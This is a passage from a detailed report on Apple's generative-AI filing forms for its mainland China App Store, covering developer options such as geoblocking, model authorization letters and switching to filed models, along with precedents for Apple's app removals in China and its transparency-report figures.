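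Blocking by internet address alone would miss people using virtual private networks (VPNs), which make them appear to be elsewhere. MacRumors noted in 2023 that many iPhone users in China have used VPNs to reach foreign apps that the authorities block. Checking the country of the user's App Store account would catch most of them. Checking both seems sensible, since an account check alone would let a visitor to Shanghai with a US account use the feature there.

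If the AI runs on the developer's servers, the developer can usually turn it off for mainland users without changing the app. The face-swapping editor doesn't use a server, so its developer would need to release a new version. In either case, the block should be working before the developer selects No.

### Apps built on Apple's own model

Apple's Foundation Models framework lets developers use the on-device model behind Apple Intelligence in their apps. Apple (2025) says the model works offline and is free for developers to run, and gives study quizzes and workout summaries as example uses. If Apple made the framework available in mainland China and accepted its own filing as proof, it would be the most convenient way for a one-person developer to offer AI there.

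Ordinary users in mainland China can't use the model yet, at least on phones that get the mainland version of Apple Intelligence. Apple said in its forum reply that the model's availability depends on region as well as hardware. Apple Intelligence is still in testing there, and Apple sent developers the third beta of iOS 27.3 on December 1, according to 快科技's *苹果iOS 27.3 Beta 3发布！正式版本月登场 果粉心心念念的国行AI马上来* (2026).

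The framework will probably work on mainland iPhones once the other features are released, but Apple doesn't seem to have confirmed this. Neither TechNode's *Apple Intelligence enters developer beta in China with Qwen integration* (2026) nor 爱范儿's *刚刚，国行 Apple 智能官宣，但满血 SiriAI 还得等* (2026) includes the framework in its list of features. 爱范儿 does report that Apple adapted its own on-device model for mainland users, so the main component is in place.

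Even then, the audience would be limited to owners of the iPhone 15 Pro, the iPhone 16 and later models. In the forum, one developer asked how to distribute an app that depends on the model, and learned that Apple has no simple setting for keeping such an app off unsuitable devices. Another hoped to build an app around the model because it is private and works offline. The reply, in Apple Developer Forums' *Foundation Models as part of OS*, was that the app would have to keep checking whether the model is available, because some phones are too old and users can turn Apple Intelligence off.

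Those checks could make a developer's answer on the China forms wrong even if the developer changes nothing. Consider a diary app that shows a "Summarize my week" button whenever Apple's model is available. On mainland iPhones the check has failed so far, so the developer can reasonably answer No. If iOS 27.3 makes the model available there, the button would appear and the No would become wrong. A developer who wants to keep the No should block the button in mainland China now.

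The check isn't a reliable geoblock. According to 爱范儿, a phone gets the mainland version of Apple Intelligence if it was bought in mainland China, or if someone uses it there with a mainland Apple account or no account. An iPhone bought in Tokyo and used in Shanghai with a Japanese account meets neither condition, so the button could already appear on it.

#### Would Apple need a letter from Apple?

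If the developer answers Yes, Apple's instructions seem to require an authorization document, because the AI is "powered by someone else's technology". Apple has published neither a document for this purpose nor an exemption. Rejecting an app because its developer had no letter from Apple would be odd, so Apple will probably find a way to handle these cases.

The developer agreement might serve as the document. *Apple Developer* on thenote.app, which summarizes Apple's developer news, reports that Apple recently updated its terms for access to Apple models. But the filing belongs to Apple's Shanghai subsidiary, so a standard agreement with another Apple company would not meet Apple's own requirement for the owner's name.

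It is also unclear whether the filing for Apple Intelligence covers other companies' apps. If it does, the diary app would be calling a filed model, so its developer might have to register the app even if Apple waived the letter.

Since iOS 27, developers can use the framework with cloud models such as Claude and Gemini as well as Apple's own, and can switch between models while the app is running, according to Apple's *What’s new in iOS 27*. An app that reaches Claude through the framework is in the same position as the chatbot with a US model. But a developer could use a filed model in mainland China and Claude elsewhere, if the filed model supports the framework.

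Apple doesn't say how developers should answer if the only AI in their app is Apple's Writing Tools. These tools let people rewrite or summarize text inside other companies' apps, so they could appear in a notes app whose developer never added any AI. No is probably the right answer for that app, because the feature is part of the phone.

### Who signs when the AI comes through a reseller?

The company that sends the bill may not be the owner in the CAC's registry, whose letter Apple requires.

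A small studio might pay a software agency for AI features, and the agency might buy access from a cloud platform that runs another company's model. The studio has a contract with the agency, the agency has one with the platform, and the platform may have one with the model's owner. These contracts can all be valid even if none of them is the document Apple describes.

The studio should first check who holds the filing number. If the model's creator holds it, the letter has to come from the creator. If the cloud platform has completed its own filing for the service, the platform is the owner on record and can sign the letter. This can happen with open-weight models, which several platforms may run under different filings.

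A service's brand name doesn't reliably show who holds its filing. The July list includes a service named "努比亚豆包大模型" ("Nubia Doubao large model") in 钛媒体's *网信办发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务备案信息*. Nubia makes phones, while Doubao is an AI brand of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. A developer couldn't tell from the name whether to ask Nubia or ByteDance for a letter.

The owner could also write a letter authorizing the agency to pass on permission, and the agency could then name the studio in a second letter. Together, the letters would prove that the studio has permission. Apple might accept them, but its instructions describe a single document from the owner, so a letter from the owner naming the studio is safer.

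One model provider can hold more than one filing. According to 爱范儿, the network permits for several mainland iPhones listed three filing numbers in late September, one for Apple Intelligence and one each for Alibaba's Qwen and Wanxiang models. So a developer who uses Qwen for text and Wanxiang for pictures should ask Alibaba for a letter that covers both. Apple's form seems designed for only one number, so the letter may be the best place to show the second.

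It is unclear how readily Alibaba, DeepSeek and Baidu write such letters for small customers. A company that spends millions on a model can expect an account manager to arrange one, but a student who spends 30 yuan a month may have only a help desk. Before writing any code, developers choosing a model for the mainland store should find out who owns the filing, whether the owner will name them in a letter, and how long that takes.

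### Four choices for a foreign or one-person developer

| Choice | What it takes | Likely delay | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to a filed Chinese model | Owner's letter, testing, registration and a security assessment | Unknown; the assessment has no time limit | Development work and model fees |
| Work with a Chinese company | A contract, possibly a separate listing, and the same AI documents | Negotiation as well as the official reviews | Fees and some control over the app |
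| Switch off the AI in mainland China | A working block and No on both forms | Often a few days, plus Apple's check | Mainland users lose the AI features |
| Leave the mainland store | Removing mainland China from the app's countries of sale | Little or none | All sales there |

A developer who switches models has to test the app again as well as change an address in the code, because another model may follow instructions differently and refuse different questions. The letter may be quick, but the security assessment could easily run past January 31. For developers outside China, it is also unclear whose seal goes on the report.

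A Chinese company can solve that problem, and many new apps need one anyway. Since 2023, Apple has required an ICP filing, which is available only to developers who have a company in China or work with a local publisher. MacRumors reported that this had already put off many foreign developers. A developer who has filed through a publisher may be able to ask the same publisher about the AI documents.

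AppInChina publishes foreign apps through its own Apple developer account in China. Because the same app may already be on sale under the foreign company's account, Apple can mistake the new listing for a duplicate and reject it. The agency suggests either removing mainland China from the worldwide listing or sending Apple an authorization letter.

A separate listing would also affect the AI forms, because AppInChina would be the developer of the mainland app and the model owner's letter would presumably need to name it. A letter the foreign developer had already obtained might be useless. The new listing would start without the old one's customer reviews, and existing customers might have to download a different app.

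A small developer needs a quote from an agency to know whether hiring one is worthwhile. In a hypothetical case, an app that earned $50 a month in mainland China would take 20 months to recover a $1,000 agency fee, not counting the cost of the model or the developer's own time.

Switching off the AI is the best choice for most small developers whose apps are useful without it. They keep their customers, don't need the documents, and can restore the feature later if they change their answers and pass Apple's check. This option suits a photo editor with one AI filter much better than a chatbot, which would be useless without AI.

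Withdrawing the chatbot from the store may be the honest choice if using a filed model isn't practical. The developer could bring it back with the right documents, although Apple might then treat it as a new app and ask for an ICP filing. Leaving before the deadline is better than waiting for Apple to remove the app, because the developer can warn subscribers and decide what to do about refunds.

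### Do the rules favor large Chinese companies?

Developers with a company in China have a clear advantage in meeting these requirements. They can get an ICP filing in their own name, have a company seal for the assessment report, and know which local office to contact. They are also more likely to use a Chinese model already. A small developer in Germany, for example, has to arrange all of this through somebody else.

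The advantage for large companies is less clear. Anyone filing their own model has to prepare thousands of test questions, however many users the app has, which is much easier for Alibaba than for a student. The rules also bring new customers to Alibaba and other owners of filed models, since every foreign developer who switches models has to use one of theirs.

But small developers don't normally need their own model, and many developers are evidently completing the lighter registration procedure. MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025) reports 233 registered apps or functions at the end of June 2025, and that number had quadrupled by October 31, 2026. The totals don't show how many of the developers are small or foreign, or how many applicants gave up.

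Apple's size didn't win it quick approval either. Mainland users have waited more than two years for Apple Intelligence, which Apple first presented in June 2024. Apple's case was harder than most because it sought approval for its own model as well as using a Chinese one. A small Chinese developer who uses DeepSeek and can get a letter probably has an easier route into the mainland store than a large American company that insists on using its own model.

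## How have Chinese rules been enforced through app stores before?

In 2020, Apple set a deadline for game developers to provide a government approval number, then removed tens of thousands of games from the mainland store because their developers had none. This process is the closest precedent for the AI forms.

| When | Grounds | Warning | Apps removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2020 | No game approval number | Deadlines, which Apple moved | About 70,000 games |
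| August 2023 | No permits for ChatGPT-like services | None known | About 100 |
| From September 2023 | No ICP filing | Until March 2024 for existing apps | No known figure |
| April 2024 | National security | None known | 4 messaging apps |
| April 2026 | Misuse of personal information | A letter with a deadline | Outcome unknown for the one known app |

### Game licenses in 2020

Games need an approval number from China's National Press and Publication Administration. In 2020, Apple asked developers to supply it by June 30 for any game that cost money or offered in-app purchases. As iMore's *Apple tells Chinese game developers that they need government approval* pointed out, Apple didn't say what would happen to developers without one.

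Apple first froze updates for the games, according to a Financial Times report cited in Pixel Envy's *Apple Removes Tens of Thousands of Games From App Store in China*. In July, developers reportedly received notice that Apple would remove their games if they had no number by July 31. On August 1, Apple removed more than 26,000 games. AppInChina estimated that about 31,000 had been removed since July 1.

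Apple then gave the remaining developers until December 31. That day it removed 39,000 games, its largest single-day removal, according to *Apple removes 39,000 game apps from China store to meet deadline*, a Reuters report published by Inquirer. The removed games included NBA 2K20 and Ubisoft's Assassin's Creed Identity, and only 74 of the 1,500 top paid games remained, so popularity or a large publisher gave a game little protection.

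At the start of December, Apple emailed developers that it would remove games by January 1 if they had no license number by December 31. Kuhns (2020), in *Apple removes nearly 39,000 unlicensed iOS games from China App Store*, noted that the removals came a day early, so a developer who received a number on the afternoon of the 31st may already have been too late. This matters for anyone planning to finish the AI forms at the last minute.

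Apple removed about 70,000 games in the two rounds, or fewer if some games returned after the summer and were removed again in December. It was still removing games years later, with more than 1,000 taken off the mainland store in each of 2023 and 2024.

### ChatGPT-like apps in August 2023

Apple gave AI developers much less time. On August 1, 2023, it removed more than 100 apps offering ChatGPT-like services, according to data from the research firm Qimai cited in Shen's *Apple removes over a hundred ChatGPT-like apps in China*. One of them, ChatGAi Plus, had been ninth on the paid app chart. In its notice, Apple told developers that their apps had already been removed, and no earlier warning is known.

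The law firm Han Kun wrote that an unnamed app store removed ChatGPT apps on July 31. The store was almost certainly Apple's, because the notice Han Kun quotes in Chinese closely matches the English notice that OpenCat's developer received and iThinkDifferent reproduced. The dates differ by one day, possibly because of the time difference with California.

Apple told developers that their apps included content that was illegal in China, but also that ChatGPT lacked the permits to operate there. These reasons don't quite match, and the second fits better, since an app that only answers questions about cooking would have the same permit problem. Apple also told developers to get a license from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, whereas on its new form it asks for a filing with the CAC.

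A source close to the regulators gave a third explanation, telling a Chinese newspaper that the apps' collection and use of data weren't standardized enough. According to TechNode (2023), the source expected the apps' return to "take a long time". But Spark, a chatbot that the Chinese company iFlytek built on its own model, was back the next morning after an update, so iFlytek could evidently fix the problem quickly. Developers of apps built on ChatGPT had no permit to show.

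### The ICP filing

Apple began asking for an ICP filing years after its rivals did. Most Chinese app stores, including Tencent's and Huawei's, had required one since at least 2017, according to *Apple enforces new check on apps in China as Beijing tightens oversight* (2023), a Reuters report in The Star. Apple's looser policy let it offer far more apps than they did.

In August 2023, a new rule required app stores and developers to file business details with regulators. In September, the CAC named 26 app stores that had complied, and Apple's wasn't among them, according to PocketGamer.biz. Apple staff had reportedly met Chinese officials to object to the rule, but Apple still began requiring the filing for new apps on September 29.

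Existing apps had until March 2024 to comply with the Chinese rule. Reuters warned that it could affect hundreds of thousands of apps, including popular foreign ones such as X and Telegram.

No mass removal seems to have followed. *Apple pulls WhatsApp, Threads from store after Beijing order* (2024), another Reuters report, published by Dawn, says that X and YouTube were both still in the mainland store in mid-April 2024. The authorities block both services, so neither is likely to have completed a filing. Apple may have decided that the rule didn't apply to them. Its help page *App information* says only that "some apps" need an ICP number. More likely, Apple enforced the rule on new apps but not on many older ones.

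### Four messaging apps in April 2024

WhatsApp, Threads, Signal and Telegram were removed from Apple's China app store for reasons other than missing paperwork. Apple said the CAC had ordered it to remove WhatsApp and Threads over national security concerns. It didn't respond to questions about Signal and Telegram, but the research firms Qimai and AppMagic found that both disappeared on the same day, according to The Express Tribune's *Apple pulls WhatsApp, Threads from China app store after Beijing order* (2024).

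People in China had downloaded the four removed apps more than 170 million times since 2017, according to a Wall Street Journal figure cited in Columbia Journalism Review's *Apple’s censorship in China is just the tip of the iceberg* (2024). The number of apps removed is therefore a poor measure of how many people a removal affects.

The exact reason is disputed. A person familiar with the decision told the Journal that the CAC objected to political content on the apps, but Apple denied this, according to a summary by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The CAC's order doesn't seem to be public, so outsiders can't check which law the CAC cited.

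### A letter about one app in 2026

Apple also passes on warnings about individual apps. In 2026, the industry ministry threatened to have an app removed over its handling of personal information. Apple's letter to the developer, *Communication Message*, left the details to an attachment and told the developer to take any questions to the ministry within 24 hours. Apple did not say whether it thought the ministry was right. That developer knew which agency had complained and where to reply, whereas a developer who fails the check on the new AI forms will be dealing with Apple's own reading of the documents.

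### Is Apple later or stricter than other stores?

Huawei introduced a routine check of AI filings before Apple did, though the exact gap is unknown. Huawei's special review of AI apps was in place by July 2026, four months before Apple's forms became known, and Huawei may have been asking for some of the documents long before that.

No public source seems to give the date when Xiaomi, OPPO, vivo or Tencent first asked for AI filings. According to a guide from DCloud, which makes software for building apps, the main phone makers' stores request licenses, filings and authorizations depending on what an app does. The guide doesn't describe their AI requirements, and the CAC didn't specify which documents Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo accept when it praised them in September 2026. Tencent's early ICP requirement doesn't show when it began asking for AI filings.

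Huawei's published list of documents allows a closer comparison.

| | Huawei | Apple |
|---|---|---|
| Who must respond | Developers of apps with AI services | Every developer in the mainland store |
| Proof of a filing | Screenshot from the algorithm filing system | Number and name of a generative AI or algorithm filing |
| Using another company's technology | That company's algorithm filing and a cooperation agreement | Filing number and an authorization document from the owner |
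| Labels | Screenshots, or a labeling statement if users can export content | No documents |
| Security assessment | Report and screenshot for AI services | Report and screenshot if the developer answers Yes on the second form |
| Companion chatbots | Additional filing and assessment documents | No additional documents |

Apple is stricter in asking every developer and may also be stricter about permission. Huawei wants the cooperation agreement to include details such as the algorithm's name or number, while Apple also checks the owner's name against the CAC's registry.

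Apple is looser in other respects. Huawei accepts a partner's algorithm filing only if it is of the "generative synthesis" type, while Apple's instructions don't mention the type. Unlike Apple, Huawei also asks for evidence of labels. Huawei's requirements for companion chatbots reflect the 2026 rules.

A developer who already has a chatbot in Huawei's store therefore has most of what Apple asks for. The permission letter is the item most likely to be missing, if the agreement Huawei accepted came from a reseller.

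Before Apple added the AI forms, it already asked for approval numbers for games and permits covering books, news and religious content. For several of these, it accepted another company's permit with a letter of authorization, much as it now does for AI models.

### How many apps does Apple remove for the Chinese government?

Apple removed 196 apps from the mainland store in 2025 after government demands, according to its *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. That was far fewer than in 2024, based on figures in heise online's *Apple's App Store transparency report*.

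| Year | Removals demanded by China | Games among them | Other apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,285 | 1,067 | 218 |
| 2024 | 1,307 | 1,131 | 176 |
| 2025 | 196 | Not in the main report | Not in the main report |

Games made up most of the earlier totals. If unlicensed games almost disappeared from the count in 2025, removals of other apps may have hardly changed. Apple publishes a separate data file that lists the agency and the law cited for each demand, and it could show whether this happened.

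China no longer has the most app removals. Meduza's *Apple removed 1,213 apps at Russia’s internet regulator’s request in 2025* (2026) reported that Russia accounted for 1,213 of the 2,045 removals worldwide in 2025, up from 171 in 2024. The Russian news site iStories believes that most of the apps removed in Russia were virtual private network (VPN) services. Vietnam came second with 335 removals.

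The main grounds for removing apps in China have shifted from illegal content to missing licenses. Apple's *Transparency Report* for the first half of 2020 said that Chinese requests were mostly about pornography or other illegal content. By the second half of 2021, Apple reported that most of the apps it removed there had been operating without a government license. The AI forms continue this shift toward checking permits.

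Apple doesn't name the removed apps in its annual report, and the removal figures exclude apps that never reached the store. Apple rejected 495,673 submissions worldwide under the legal section of its guidelines in 2025, but doesn't say in the main report how many of those concerned Chinese law. The figures also can't include apps that developers withdrew, or chose not to submit, because they expected a rejection.

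Apple counted unlicensed games as government removals in 2023 and 2024, and it might treat AI apps the same way. But if Apple removes a chatbot on February 1, 2027 because the developer has no filing, and no agency has asked about that app, it may count the removal as one under its own rules. China's 2027 total of government removals could then stay low even if thousands of AI apps disappeared.

Appeals against app removals rarely succeed. Developers in mainland China made 5,431 appeals against removals of all kinds in 2025, and Apple restored 71 apps, or about 1.3%. In 2024, it restored 78 after 6,978 appeals, according to MacRumors' *Apple Shares 2024 App Store Data* (2025). The US rate in 2025 was not much higher, at about 2.2%. Apple says most appeals fail because the apps were illegal or fraudulent. A developer who only uploaded the wrong letter should have better prospects, since Apple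 describes a way to correct the form without an appeal.

### Does Apple do more than the law requires?

GreatFire, a group that monitors Chinese internet censorship, runs AppleCensorship, a project that tracks which apps are missing from each store. After the messaging apps disappeared, AppleCensorship's *Apple Must End Its Unquestioning Compliance with CAC Orders* (2024) accused Apple of carrying out the government's directives without challenge. The project's report *Isolation By Design* criticizes the absence of apps about political dissent, Tibetans, Uyghurs and LGBTQ+ issues, and calls on Apple to disclose rejections as well as removals.

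The Tech Transparency Project's *National Security* questioned the accuracy of Apple's disclosures about China, which listed 805 removals between July 2018 and June 2019. Another AppleCensorship report discusses censored apps that are missing from Apple's figures.

Apple says it has to follow the law in every country where it operates, "even when we disagree". iClarified's *Apple Posts Transparency Report Revealing Government App Takedown Requests* (2019) quotes Apple as saying that it complies with removal requests only as far as the law requires. In a statement in Distilling Frenzy's *Part 6 App Store and Censorship*, Apple says its lawyers check that each request has a valid legal basis before deciding whether to comply. Apple also argues that leaving China would be worse for its users.

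The licensing cases suggest that Apple did less than the authorities wanted for as long as it could, which is hard to reconcile with the charge of unquestioning compliance. Apple extended the deadline for games. It asked for ICP filings about six years after its rivals did, and reportedly argued with officials first. Even then, it seems to have left X and YouTube in the store.

The removal of WhatsApp supports Apple's claim that it was following an order, but doesn't show whether the order was lawful or whether Apple challenged it. Apple's silence about Signal and Telegram weakens its position, because if the CAC ordered those removals too, Apple could have said so, as it did for WhatsApp and Threads.

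The 2023 AI removals don't fully fit either account. Apple told OpenCat's developer that it was acting "based on our review", and no order naming the apps is public. But the deep synthesis provisions already required stores to check AI apps, so Apple had a legal reason to review them. The provisions didn't require removal in every case; they also allowed a warning, which would have given developers time to switch to another model.

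Critics have their strongest case on apps about politics, minorities and sexuality. Missing licenses can explain why a game or a chatbot disappears, but they don't explain well a pattern across apps on those subjects. AppleCensorship can show that an app is unavailable in the mainland store, but often not whether the government demanded this, Apple decided it, or the developer never offered the app there. Apple could largely settle the question by publishing the names of the apps it removes and the legal grounds for removing them.

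None of these cases shows what would happen if Apple left mainland China. Customers there would presumably lose an official source of many apps that have caused no dispute. Still, part of the harm from each removal comes from Apple's own design. In *Apple Removes Messaging Apps From Chinese App Store*, Tsai argues that Apple chose to make its store a single point of failure. If iPhone owners in Shanghai could easily install Signal from its developer's website, an order to Apple would matter less. In 2023, some iPhone users in China planned to get around the restrictions with Apple accounts from other countries.

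Apple also follows unwelcome orders outside China. In 2025, it removed 39 ByteDance apps from the US store to comply with an American law, then restored them on February 13 after an executive order. This supports Apple's claim that it follows local law everywhere, but critics of the China removals object as much to what Chinese law is used for as to Apple's compliance.

### What do these cases suggest for February 2027?

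Apple will probably remove AI apps whose developers answer Yes and have no filing. It did so with far less warning in 2023, and in 2020 it removed tens of thousands of apps in a day. A short extension wouldn't be surprising, since the games deadline moved from June to July and then to December. But relying on one would be risky, because about 31,000 games were already gone from the store before the December deadline.

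It is much harder to predict what will happen to apps without AI whose developers never fill in the forms. Under Apple's wording, they should disappear from the store too. There could be many of them, given that Apple removed 72,271 apps worldwide in 2025 under a design guideline, as part of a cleanup of outdated apps. But the ICP case suggests that Apple may be patient with older apps, and removing thousands of harmless apps without AI would not help the CAC's campaign against unfiled AI. Apple might block their updates first, as it did with games in 2020 and with the age-rating questions in January 2026.

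A smaller share of apps should fail under the AI rules than under the game rules, for two reasons. A game needs its own approval number, while many AI apps can share the filing of one model. A developer can also switch off an AI feature and answer No on the declaration, which is easier than making a paid game free.

The danger for chatbots may also be lower now than the 2023 removals suggest. Those removals happened two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, so developers couldn't yet use a model filed under those rules. There are now more than 1,200 filed services, and developers have had since at least mid-November to choose one. Little has changed since OpenCat's removal, though, for an app that depends on ChatGPT.

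The messaging case is the least useful guide to the deadline, because no document would have prevented WhatsApp's removal. But it shows that the CAC can have an app removed at any time, so an app with a declaration verified in January could still be ordered off the store in March.
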